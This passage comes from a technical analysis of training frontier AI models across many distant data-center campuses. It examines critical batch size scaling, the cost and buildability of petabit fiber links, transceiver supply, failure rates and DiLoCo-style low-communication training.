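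Those results do not rule out the 23-site design, because the simulation synchronizes the model layer by layer, in many separate exchanges. According to Papavasileiou and colleagues, training software typically bundles gradients into messages of 1 to 100 megabytes. At 100 gigabytes per second, even a 100-megabyte message takes only 1 millisecond to send, while the signal needs 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km (author's arithmetic). If each message has to wait for the previous one to arrive, the link is idle most of the time and the delay recurs with every message. Epoch AI's design instead sends the gradient as a nearly continuous stream, so the delay occurs only once.

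Two of the simulation's results fit this explanation. In a test with 256 GPUs, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap by at most 0.66 percent. Hollow-core fiber, which shortens the delay by about a third, cut the H100 slowdown by the same proportion. Papavasileiou and colleagues left grouping gradients into larger exchanges to future work, so they simulated software written for one building running unchanged over a long link.

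The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. If an H100 cluster is three times as fast as an A100 cluster at short range, a 26-fold slowdown would make it take about twice as long per step as an A100 cluster slowed fourfold (author's arithmetic). Yet the paper states that H100 clusters still finish each step sooner. It also reports no batch size, so readers can't tell how long a step lasted. The finding that distance matters more for faster chips and less for larger models is more reliable than the size of the slowdown.

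Measurements on real hardware confirm that poor links slow training, though at a much smaller scale. In *Taming Latency and Bandwidth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four machines with one GPU each. With a link of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the machines kept about 35 percent of their full throughput. With a tenth of the bandwidth and five times the delay, they kept 15 percent. Even the faster link had less than a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, so the experiment is a better guide to training over the public internet than over dedicated fiber.

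### How large can a batch become?

Since the batch decides so much, the evidence on its limits deserves more weight than any assumption about fiber. Researchers measure the critical batch size by training the same model to the same quality with different batches and recording how much text each one needs. The results roughly follow a curve that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch / critical batch)

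Training with a batch well below the critical size takes little more than the minimum amount of text needed to reach a given quality. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum amount of text and twice the minimum number of steps to reach the same quality.

The figure of 1.1 billion tokens comes from a formula in *Power Lines*, by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025). At the chip company Cerebras, they trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that the critical batch grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training text and does not depend on model size. Their fitted law puts the critical batch at 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, where D is the minimum number of training tokens. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, this gives about 1.1 billion tokens per batch.

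They also checked the trend on their largest model. One run used about 4 million tokens per batch and 23 tokens per parameter, and another used twice the batch size and 30 tokens per parameter. The two reached almost exactly the same quality, which implies a critical batch of 9.4 million tokens, close to the 8.7 million that the law predicts (author's arithmetic). The law also fits an older result from BERT, a 2018 language model. It predicts a critical batch of about 12 million tokens for BERT, and engineers who had sped up BERT's training with larger batches saw no further gain when they went from 8 million to 17 million.

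*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) independently reached nearly the same law, using different text, shorter sequences and different training settings. It defines the critical batch more strictly, as the point where training needs 20 percent more text than the minimum. Bergsma and colleagues converted the results to a common definition and found exponents of 0.47 and 0.462. At 2,000 trillion tokens, the earlier law would allow a batch of about 1.8 billion tokens (author's arithmetic).

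That agreement is encouraging, but the 23-site run would use about 3,600 times as much text as the largest training set in *Power Lines*. Over so large an extrapolation, small differences in the exponent have large effects. If the critical batch grew only as the cube root of the training text, starting from the same value at 100 billion tokens, it would reach about 300 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, and waiting in the 23-site design would rise from 4.5 to 16 percent (author's arithmetic). The 2024 report used a similar cube-root rule, based on model size, in its analysis of delays inside a cluster.

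In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a training schedule that many recent models use, in which the size of the parameter adjustments stays constant for most of the run. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early in training, smaller batches needed less text, as the 2018 curve predicts, but later, larger batches needed less. They conclude that a single critical size does not describe such runs, and replace it with a minimum batch for reaching a given quality and an optimal batch that needs the least text. Both rise as the model improves, which supports the earlier upward trend and favors increasing the batch during training.

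*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise proposes a formula with an optimal batch size, because the older curve implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the least training text. It also cites earlier findings that the critical batch size grows mainly with the number of training tokens.

A different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may allow still larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests one such optimizer. With 10.4 billion training tokens, raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss, a measure of prediction error, by no more than 0.004. In a comparable run by Bergsma and colleagues, with 12 billion tokens, the loss at a batch of 2 million was about 0.03 above its best value. The models and texts differ, so this is only a hint that better optimizers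 could make multi-site training easier.

A single campus also benefits from large batches. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a three-month run on one cluster would start to lose utilization at about 2e28 FLOP, because moving data between and within chips would take longer than the arithmetic. That estimate assumes batches grow as the cube root of model size. If they grew at close to the square root of the amount of training text, the loss would not start until about 3e30 FLOP. Slow growth in batch size would therefore reduce the utilization of large runs even on one campus, though it would affect runs across distant campuses sooner.

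Developers may still prefer to stay below the critical size. For 15 trillion tokens, the size of the largest known training sets in 2024, the law from *Power Lines* gives about 120 million tokens per batch, roughly twice DeepSeek-V3's maximum. The next table shows why a smaller batch can shorten training in the 23-site design, assuming a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens (author's arithmetic). The last column compares the total training time with that of an ideal run that needs the minimum text and has no waiting time.

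| Batch | Text needed | Waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million tokens | 1.06 × minimum | 79% | 1.9 × ideal |
| 220 million tokens | 1.2 × minimum | 23% | 1.5 × ideal |
| 1.1 billion tokens | 2 × minimum | 4.5% | 2.1 × ideal |

The batch size with the least waiting is the slowest way to reach a given quality, because it needs so much extra text. The fastest batch size is about a fifth of the critical size. A single campus with the same chips could use that batch size without the long-distance exchange and finish in 1.2 times the ideal time. Distance would therefore add about 23 percent to the training time, rather than 5 percent. Links of 20 Pbps would reduce this to about 9 percent, and overlapping part of the exchange with the backward pass would reduce it further.

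## Can the fiber links be built, and what do they cost?

The 23-site design needs 6 Pbps between neighboring campuses to keep synchronization short. Epoch AI priced that network at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. That estimate excludes the transceivers that send and receive the light, which would add about $1.7 billion (author's arithmetic). With them included, the network would cost about 1 percent as much as the buildings and servers it connects. Permits, amplifier sites and scarce optical parts are more likely than cost to delay the network.

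### How a link reaches petabits per second

A transceiver is a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Inside a data center, transceivers usually encode data only in the brightness of the light. Coherent transceivers, which companies use over longer distances, also shift the timing of the light wave and use two polarizations at once, so each symbol they send can carry 8 bits. A single coherent transceiver now carries 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) in each direction on one wavelength of infrared light.

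A device called a multiplexer then combines many wavelengths on one strand of glass. A link uses a pair of strands, one for each direction. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), an account by the company's network engineers, describes links between AI sites that put 64 wavelengths on each pair:

- 64 wavelengths × 800 Gbps = 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair
- 6,000 Tbps ÷ 51.2 Tbps = 117 fiber pairs, or about 120

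A single cable can hold that many. Epoch AI assumes one with 288 strands, and *ILAs*, by the contractor Network Connex, reports that most cables entering amplifier sites have 864, enough for about 22 Pbps (author's arithmetic). A developer short of fiber can also send more data through each pair. In *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (2026), Helen Xenos of the optical-equipment maker Ciena describes a larger device that reaches 76.8 Tbps per pair. At that rate, 6 Pbps would take 79 pairs.

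Light fades as it travels, so a long route needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 km. The amplifier strengthens all the wavelengths together without converting them to electrical signals. Patel and colleagues explain that an equalizer after every three amplifiers corrects the differences that build up between wavelengths. Amplifiers also add noise, and on some routes of several thousand kilometers the signal must be regenerated partway, which means converting the light to electrical signals, cleaning them up and sending them on with a new set of transceivers.

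A signal's reach depends on its data rate. Cisco (2026) lists a reach of more than 1,000 km for its 800 Gbps long-distance module. Juniper's *800ZR and 800G OpenZR+ Transceiver* lists only 450 km at 800 Gbps, but 900 km at 600 Gbps and 1,800 km at 400 Gbps. A signal in the 23-site ring only has to reach the next site, because each site has to add its own gradient. Neighboring sites are 209 km apart on average, so most of the links are well within reach.

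Two of the links are harder to build because the power plants in Georgia and South Carolina are at least 500 km from the nearest other plant, in Virginia, and a ring has to cross that gap twice (author's arithmetic, from the plants' coordinates). On Juniper's figures, those two links would have to drop to 600 Gbps per wavelength, so each would need 157 fiber pairs, up from 117. Regenerating the signal halfway instead would take 15,000 more transceivers per link.

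### What the 2025 estimate includes

Epoch AI assumes that digging a trench and laying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and that the fiber and its casing add $6,700. Over 4,800 km, this comes to roughly $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 network switches at around $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across all the sites. Epoch AI compares the combined $410 million with $90 billion for constructing the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

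The trenching figure is reasonable. It comes from a median of $16.25 per foot for underground work, and the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber Deployment Annual Report* gives a typical range of $11 to $24. At the top of that range, the ring would cost about $120 million more (author's arithmetic). Those prices come from broadband projects of all kinds, so a route through mountains or cities could cost more per foot.

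Epoch AI probably undercounts the switches. Its count provides just enough ports for the long-haul links, and connecting the switches to the servers would take as many again, adding $120 million (author's arithmetic). Long links may also need a more expensive type of switch. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which describes the network of a one-gigawatt cluster, says the company uses switches with large memory buffers for its longer cables.

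### The missing transceivers

The largest omission is the transceivers. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 wavelengths at 800 Gbps each, and every wavelength needs a transceiver at both ends. The ring has 23 links, so it needs 345,000 transceivers.

Few buyers disclose what they pay. A forecast by the market research firm Cignal AI, *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025), implies a price of about $5,000 per module, based on revenue of just over $1 billion from shipments of just over 200,000 modules. At that price, the ring's transceivers would cost about $1.7 billion, four times the total in Epoch AI's estimate (author's arithmetic).

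For a high estimate, FS's retail listing *Customized 400G DWDM Tunable Coherent QSFP-DD DCO* prices an older module with half the speed at $10,099. Buying two for every 800 Gbps would bring the total to $7 billion. This is close to an upper limit because a company ordering hundreds of thousands of modules would pay far less than retail.

### The amplifier allowance

Epoch AI left amplifiers out of the total but estimated in a note that they would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or $2.4 to $4.8 million. That looks too low. With an amplifier every 80 km, the ring has 60 spans. Campuses sit at 23 of the points where spans meet, which leaves about 37 separate amplifier sites, so the estimate allows $65,000 to $130,000 per site (author's arithmetic). According to NTIA's *Costs at-a-Glance* (2017), a US government summary of grant projects, a shelter for network equipment alone cost $326,000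 to $342,000, and a backup generator another $70,000 to $182,000.

One shelter per site may not be enough either. Xenos states that a conventional shelter, or hut, can amplify 16 fiber pairs, so 120 pairs would need eight huts at every site. With generators but excluding amplifiers, the huts would cost $120 to $155 million at NTIA's prices (author's arithmetic). Ciena now sells equipment that it says can amplify 128 pairs in a single rack, so each site would need only one hut. Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks* reports that Cisco and Nokia have announced their own versions.

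The table leaves out the amplifiers themselves, which are harder to price. They would add $1 billion only if they cost about $225,000 per fiber pair at every site (author's arithmetic).

| Item | Epoch AI | Recalculated | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trench, fiber and casing | $290 million | $290 million | $410 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Transceivers | not listed | $1.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
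| Amplifier huts and generators | outside the total | $120 million | $155 million |
| Total | $410 million | $2.4 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Compared with construction | 0.5% | 2.6% | 9% |
| Compared with construction and servers | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

Epoch AI's claim that the network adds less than 1 percent to construction costs is therefore wrong by a factor of about three at the more likely prices. Its broader conclusion still holds, because a developer willing to spend $240 billion on buildings and servers would be very unlikely to abandon the project over another $2.4 billion.

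The corrected figures change which design is cheapest. Most of Epoch AI's total was trenching, which depends on distance, but most of the corrected total is transceivers, whose number depends on the number of links. Five 2 GW campuses in a ring would need 75,000 transceivers instead of 345,000, saving about $1.35 billion (author's arithmetic). Fewer, larger campuses are cheaper to connect even if they are farther apart, as long as the signal needs no regeneration.

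A second route for each link would guard against a cut cable. Meta's design can switch the light to another fiber path without a second set of ports, so duplicating the whole ring would require few extra transceivers. It would add about $290 million for trenching and fiber, plus the cost of more amplifier sites (author's arithmetic).

The network's share of the total cost doesn't rise near the top of the multi-site range either. A 45 GW system with 23 sites and 20 Pbps links would need 1.15 million transceivers, which would cost $5.8 billion at the same unit price. The system's buildings and servers would cost more than $1 trillion at Epoch AI's unit costs (author's arithmetic).

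### How the design compares with real links

Epoch AI notes that 6 Pbps is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps. The comparison makes the design look more extreme than it is, because companies routinely bury hundreds of fiber pairs on land. Undersea cables often have only 8 to 12, according to Patel and colleagues, because each additional pair makes the cable more expensive to build and lay.

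A better comparison is a link between two data centers 83 km apart, which the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling in October 2026. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's figures of 136 Tbps and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The delay is plausible, since light in fiber needs 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip (author's arithmetic).

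WhiteFiber's link has about 1/44 of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, but it uses only 12 strands. It carries 23 Tbps per fiber pair, less than half as much as Meta's design. WhiteFiber (2026) said that an earlier test, at 111 Tbps, used only part of the available spectrum. The link could send the gradient of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in about 80 milliseconds at two bytes per entry (author's arithmetic). It has enough bandwidth for today's models, but not for one with 72 trillion parameters.

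Meta's links are much larger. In October 2025, the company wrote that the link between one pair of its AI sites had twice the capacity of the global backbone it had spent ten years building. By February 2026, it was describing capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of regions. At 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair, a link of that size would take about 310 to 940 pairs (author's arithmetic). Xenos also describes a real link between AI sites that uses "hundreds of fiber pairs."

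| Link | Bandwidth | Distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber | 0.136 Pbps | 83 km | company's figure for a product on sale |
| MAREA | 0.2 Pbps | across the Atlantic | system capacity |
| Between regions | 1 Pbps | hundreds of km or more | Patel and colleagues' 2024 expectation |
| Within a region | 5 Pbps | under 100 km | Patel and colleagues' 2024 expectation |
| 23-site design | 6 Pbps | 209 km on average | Epoch AI's assumption |
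| Meta's region pairs | 16–48 Pbps | not stated | company's description of its design |

Bandwidth alone is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the design, but distance still is, to some extent. Meta said in 2025 that its first AI links needed none of the intermediate amplifier sites that become necessary beyond about 150 km. Ciena's *Developing the first tailored optical solutions for scale across AI applications* reports that customers told the company to avoid such sites "at all costs". None of these companies has described a working 6 Pbps link over several hundred kilometers. Such a link would use the same wavelengths and fiber as a shorter one, with amplifier sites added.

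A developer could also avoid most of those sites by placing campuses less than 150 km apart. A chain of campuses could still cross several states and draw on many power plants.

### Permits and construction

A small link can use fiber already in the ground, because owners often bury more than they need. WhiteFiber, for example, leases its 12 strands from Zayo, a large network operator. A 6 Pbps link needs about 240 strands on the same route, and Meta says it needs so much fiber that in most cases it has to lay new fiber.

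Builders have laid long-distance fiber quickly and on a large scale before. Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025), a proposal for redesigning amplifier sites, reports that US operators extended their intercity fiber routes from 32,250 km in 1985 to 134,570 km in 1989. At that pace, 4,800 km would take a little over two months (author's arithmetic). But that was the combined pace of many companies building many routes at once, and a developer building one ring has to wait for its slowest section.

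Recent projects are slower. California approved a public network of roughly 8,000 miles in 2021 and had built about half of it by June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Lighting the Network* (2026). That is about 6,400 km in five years, somewhat more than the whole 23-site ring (author's arithmetic). A private company with a single purpose might build faster. Zayo has started work on three long-haul routes at once, from Chicago to Columbus, Chicago to Minneapolis and Phoenix to Tucson, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo Adds Long-Haul Fiber Routes and Full 400G Enablement*. Together they are about a third as long as the ring.

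Permits cost little but can delay construction. Syringa Networks (2025) budgeted for 97 water crossings on a fiber project in western Idaho, at about $650 per permit, or $63,000 in all. The canal companies would allow crossings only between mid-October and mid-April, so a crew that missed the window could lose half a year. On federal land, agencies must approve or reject a completed application within 270 days, according to Compute Law Blog. A ring through a dozen states would also need permission from state highway departments, local governments and private owners, each with its own timetable.

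Amplifier sites need their own permits, in addition to those for the fiber route. Meta expected that sites for its fiber counts would be "quite large" and would take longer to approve and build. If one site fails, the whole route between two cities fails, and if one site cannot be expanded, the route's capacity cannot grow. Supplying power is also difficult because the sites are often remote and the equipment in a single rack now draws 2–4 kilowatts, up from 600–800 watts a few years ago. Meta wants huts that arrive flat-packed and take three or four days to put up, but these would not shorten the wait for land, permits or an electricity connection.

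### The supply of optical parts

The 345,000 transceivers would have exceeded the number that Cignal AI expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. Their cost is close to a year's sales for this part of the market. Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that network operators spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on coherent modules of all speeds bought directly from suppliers. The 800 Gbps type is new. Acacia, which describes itself as the market leader, reports in *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module* that it has shipped 25,000 ports at that speed and 750,000 at 400 Gbps.

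Demand for the optical modules that connect data centers already exceeds production. Rob Shore, a marketing head at Nokia, writes in Lightwave's *Keeping up with production in the face of an 800G ZR/ZR+ pluggable surge* that lasers are in short supply and that signal-processing chips can take more than nine months to arrive. Chip factories often give priority to GPUs, which earn them more, so the AI boom is delaying parts needed to connect AI data centers. Nokia sells these modules, and Shore uses the shortage to argue for its way of making them. But Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) also reports that shortages are slowing the usual fall in prices and that suppliers are racing to fill Meta's orders.

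Amplifier equipment comes from only a few companies. Cisco, Ciena and Nokia supply about 90 percent of the optical transport systems that cloud companies buy, according to Fierce Network's *Cisco debuts optical line system, pluggables to reduce power and footprint*. Sales of systems that let the buyer choose transceivers separately rose by nearly 90 percent in a year, as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* reports for the third quarter of 2026. Suppliers are evidently expanding, but a developer that needs dozens of sites at once has few alternatives if a supplier falls behind.

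These shortages matter more for a network due in 2027 than for one due in 2030. A developer can order transceivers while crews are still digging. Shore cites a Cignal AI forecast that shipments of 800 Gbps modules will grow by 145 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. At that rate, shipments would rise from 200,000 in 2026 to about 2.9 million in 2029. The 23-site ring would take 12 percent of that year's output, and the 20 Pbps version would take about 40 percent (author's arithmetic). A company planning the larger network would have to spread its orders over several years or persuade suppliers to build factories for it.

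## Can training methods tolerate slow links and failures?

A developer short of fiber or transceivers can also change the training method. The best-tested alternative, DiLoCo, lets each campus train alone for tens or hundreds of steps between exchanges, which reduces the data on the links by the same factor. In tests with two to four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model, its loss (the measure of prediction error) was within 0.3 percent of ordinary data parallelism's. But the penalty grows with the number of sites, and no published test comes near frontier scale. Newer versions also keep a failure at one site from stopping the others, which matters because at 10 GW, failures could waste more chip time than slow links do.

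### Why one failed chip stops the whole run

In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest one. If a chip fails, the all-reduce can't finish, and most developers restart the entire run from its last saved state. Adding chips makes failures more frequent and restarts slower. Long-haul links add cables and amplifier sites that can also fail.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper by Meta engineers, reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. With 98,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes. About 200 seconds of that went to reopening the connections between GPUs, up from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs. The engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If each restart took 10 minutes, that would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training,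 or 44 percent.

One solution lets each copy of the model fail separately. In the only full-scale test, 12 copies, each on 8,192 GPUs, ran across four neighboring buildings, and the engineers shut one copy down. The other 11 paused, then continued without it. To rejoin, a restarted copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zeros for one step. It then receives the same total gradient as the others, so all the copies match again.

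Meta calculates that this raises useful time from 44 to 80 percent. Of every 18 minutes, all 12 copies work for 8, the whole run stalls for 3, and 11 copies work for the other 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The test had a second stall of about 100 seconds, when the failed copy rejoined. With both stalls counted, useful time would be about 72 percent (author's arithmetic). Half of the first stall came from a power-control feature and a software bug, and the engineers say they have found solutions to both. Without those delays, the two stalls would total about 3 minutes and the 80 percent figure would still be correct.

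The failure rate is uncertain too. If a 100,000-GPU job failed as often per server as the 32,000-GPU job, with eight GPUs per server, it would fail every 50 minutes instead of every 18. Useful time would then be 80 percent with ordinary restarts and 93 percent with Meta's design (author's arithmetic).

Either rate would be a serious problem at 10 GW. Epoch AI's example has about 3.7 million GPUs, so one would fail every 30 to 80 seconds (author's arithmetic). A run that took 10 minutes to restart would make almost no progress. Meta's design would not be enough either, because each failure still pauses every copy for more than a minute. A single 10 GW campus would face the same problem, since the failure rate depends mainly on the number of chips, not the distance between them.

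### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, comes from Google DeepMind. Each site holds a full copy of the model, as in data parallelism, but the sites exchange changes in their parameters instead of a gradient for every step. One round, using the toy model with parameters 5.0 and 2.0 and invented numbers, goes as follows:

1. Both sites start from 5.0 and 2.0.
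2. Each site trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of ordinary steps, called inner steps. After 100 of them, site A has reached 5.6 and 1.5, and site B has reached 5.2 and 1.1.
3. Each site calculates how far it has moved. Site A has moved by +0.6 and −0.5, and site B by +0.2 and −0.9.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them, which gives +0.4 and −0.7. DiLoCo treats this average as if it were a gradient and calls it the outer gradient.
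5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the outer gradient to the starting values. Simply adding it would give 5.4 and 1.3. Both sites then start the next round from the same new values.

Simple addition works poorly in practice. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best results with an outer optimizer that uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Parameters that keep moving in the same direction then move faster.

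Unlike an ordinary all-reduce, this procedure does not reproduce what a single site would have computed. Each site spends most of the round training a slightly different model, and averaging two good models does not always produce a good one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

In the main 2023 experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and shared their changes every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same text, computation and number of steps. Using the same computation for eight times as many smaller steps gave a lower perplexity, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Sharing changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

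### How much bandwidth it saves

Exchanging changes every 100 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. The required bandwidth can fall by less, because the original DiLoCo method sends everything in one burst while the chips wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for Llama 3.1 405B in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second (Gbps) and DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 34 Gbps, only about a tenfold reduction. Data parallelism does relatively well here because it sends most of its traffic during the backward pass.

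Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the burst with three changes. They divided the model into fragments and synchronized them one after another, which spread the traffic over the round. The sites kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result when it arrived. The researchers also rounded each transmitted number to 4 bits. Compared with data parallelism, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens then took 1.1 terabytes of traffic instead of 441, and the loss was 2.66 instead of 2.67. Most of these tests used only two copies of the model.

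The table applies these methods to Epoch AI's 23-site design, with 72 trillion parameters and 4.8 seconds of computation per step (author's arithmetic). The second column allows the chips to wait for 5 percent of their computing time. The last two columns assume that traffic flows continuously and never delays the chips.

| Steps between exchanges | One burst, 16 bits | Continuous, 16 bits | Continuous, 4 bits |
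|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (synchronous) | 5,400 Tbps | – | – |
| 30 | 160 Tbps | 8 Tbps | 2 Tbps |
| 100 | 48 Tbps | 2.4 Tbps | 0.6 Tbps |
| 500 | 10 Tbps | 0.5 Tbps | 0.1 Tbps |

With 100 steps between exchanges, even the burst would fit on one 51.2 Tbps fiber pair in Meta's backbone design. The ring would need about 2,800 transceivers instead of 345,000, reducing their cost from around $1.7 billion to around $14 million (author's arithmetic). A developer could probably lease that much fiber on existing routes instead of building new ones.

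DiLoCo also reduces the dependence on very large batches. In the 23-site design, with batches of 63 million tokens, communication over 6 Pbps links would add 79 percent to the computing time of a synchronous run, but less than 3 percent if the sites exchanged updates every 30 steps (author's arithmetic). If the critical batch size grows more slowly than expected, less frequent exchanges could compensate. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches. Its results changed much less than those of data parallelism, which got worse quickly as the batch grew.

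### Islands that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps every site on the same schedule, so a failure at one can delay the rest. Google DeepMind and Google Research removed that dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) by dividing the chips into islands that never wait for each other. Each island runs standard data parallelism internally, and a group of ordinary processors keeps the shared model and acts as a hub.

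The researchers divided the model into 24 fragments. At every step, each island sends one fragment to the hub, so each fragment synchronizes once every 24 steps. The hub merges the fragments that have arrived, giving more weight to islands that have processed more text. The islands receive the result two steps later. An island that briefly drops out catches up from the next updates. After a longer failure, it copies the current model from a working island while the others continue training.

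The hub needs only one island's update to proceed, but in a test with slow chips, waiting briefly for more updates made the model much more accurate. The researchers combined two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest islands ran 18 percent behind the fastest. When the hub waited for all eight islands, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, they did useful work 100 percent of the time, but average accuracy on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Giving late islands a short grace period, within the hub's spare time, kept useful work at 100 percent and brought accuracy back to 37.0 percent.

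*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), reports two comparisons with data parallelism, both from simulations. The method required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism, and its useful time was 88 percent, compared with 27 percent. The table lists these simulated results separately from the results of real training.

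| Result | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on text and image tests | 68.0% and 55.3% | 67.8% and 56.2% | real training, no failures |
| 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, same tests | 69.8% and 58.6% | 69.7% and 59.4% | real training, simulated failures |
| 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, time per step | about the same as at one site | more than 10 times as long | real run |
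| Bandwidth for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | simulation |
| Useful time with 1.2 million chips | 88% | 27% or 58% | simulation |

The 12-billion-parameter run used eight islands in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, connected at only 2 to 5 Gbps. It is the best evidence that the method works over real distances. The paper reports the run's speed but no accuracy scores. It also calls the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a synchronous run would reserve much more bandwidth.

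The bandwidth simulation assumes one-second steps, 4-bit updates and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. With 16-bit updates, DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps, so rounding the updates to 4 bits reduces the required bandwidth by a factor of four and the training method reduces it by a factor of 60. Five-second steps would cut the bandwidth both methods need to about a fifth.

The 27 percent figure for useful time is a weak baseline because it describes a run that cannot continue without its failed chips. Google already has software that shrinks a synchronous run to the healthy chips after a short pause, and with it data parallelism reaches 58 percent useful time. Both figures assume that each chip fails once a year on average. Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs equals one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, about 4 million GPUs would together fail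 as often as Google's 1.2 million simulated chips, so failures in the simulation are about as frequent as they would be in Epoch AI's 10 GW example (author's arithmetic).

If the simulation is right, a synchronous 10 GW run would lose about 40 percent of its chip time to failures, while waiting for the links would add only a few percent to its computing time. Dividing the run into eight islands would reduce the loss from failures to 12 percent, and 16 islands would reduce it to 7 percent. The researchers' rule is that a system with eight islands has the same share of useful time as a single system with an eighth of the chips. A developer could also get this gain by dividing one large campus into islands.

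### Does the quality penalty shrink with scale?

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They tuned data parallelism and DiLoCo separately for models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion. With DiLoCo, the sites exchanged changes every 30 steps. The table shows the difference between DiLoCo's loss and data parallelism's.

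| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, then stops shrinking. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to the smaller models, and these predict that DiLoCo with four copies would overtake data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and have a 0.3 percent lower loss at 10 billion (author's arithmetic). In the actual 10-billion-parameter run, DiLoCo's loss was 0.3 percent higher than data parallelism's. The difference is small, and the settings for the larger models were predictions, but the result is a reason not to extend the curves to trillions of parameters.

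A small difference in loss can represent a lot of computation, because loss falls slowly as runs grow. On the fitted curve for data parallelism, a 0.3 percent higher loss is equivalent to having about 6 percent less compute, and a 1.1 percent higher loss to having about 20 percent less (author's arithmetic). A single campus could also use DiLoCo's outer optimizer, which lowered the loss even with one copy of the model. Compared with that stronger baseline, the 10-billion-parameter run with four copies performed as if it had about 10 percent less compute, while the run with two copies had no penalty.

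Other tests are less favorable. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), DiLoCo's loss was 2.9 percent higher than that of data parallelism. A schedule that adjusted the time between exchanges reduced the difference to 2.2 percent, with 73 exchanges instead of 100. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that 1,000 steps between exchanges hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. This seems to contradict Charles and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate longer gaps better, but they tested gaps of at most 300 steps. Model size also may not explain the difference in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, because its 160-million-parameter model was trained on different text from the 600-million one. The safest reading is that the evidence supports gaps of 30 to 100 steps well, but not gaps of 1,000.

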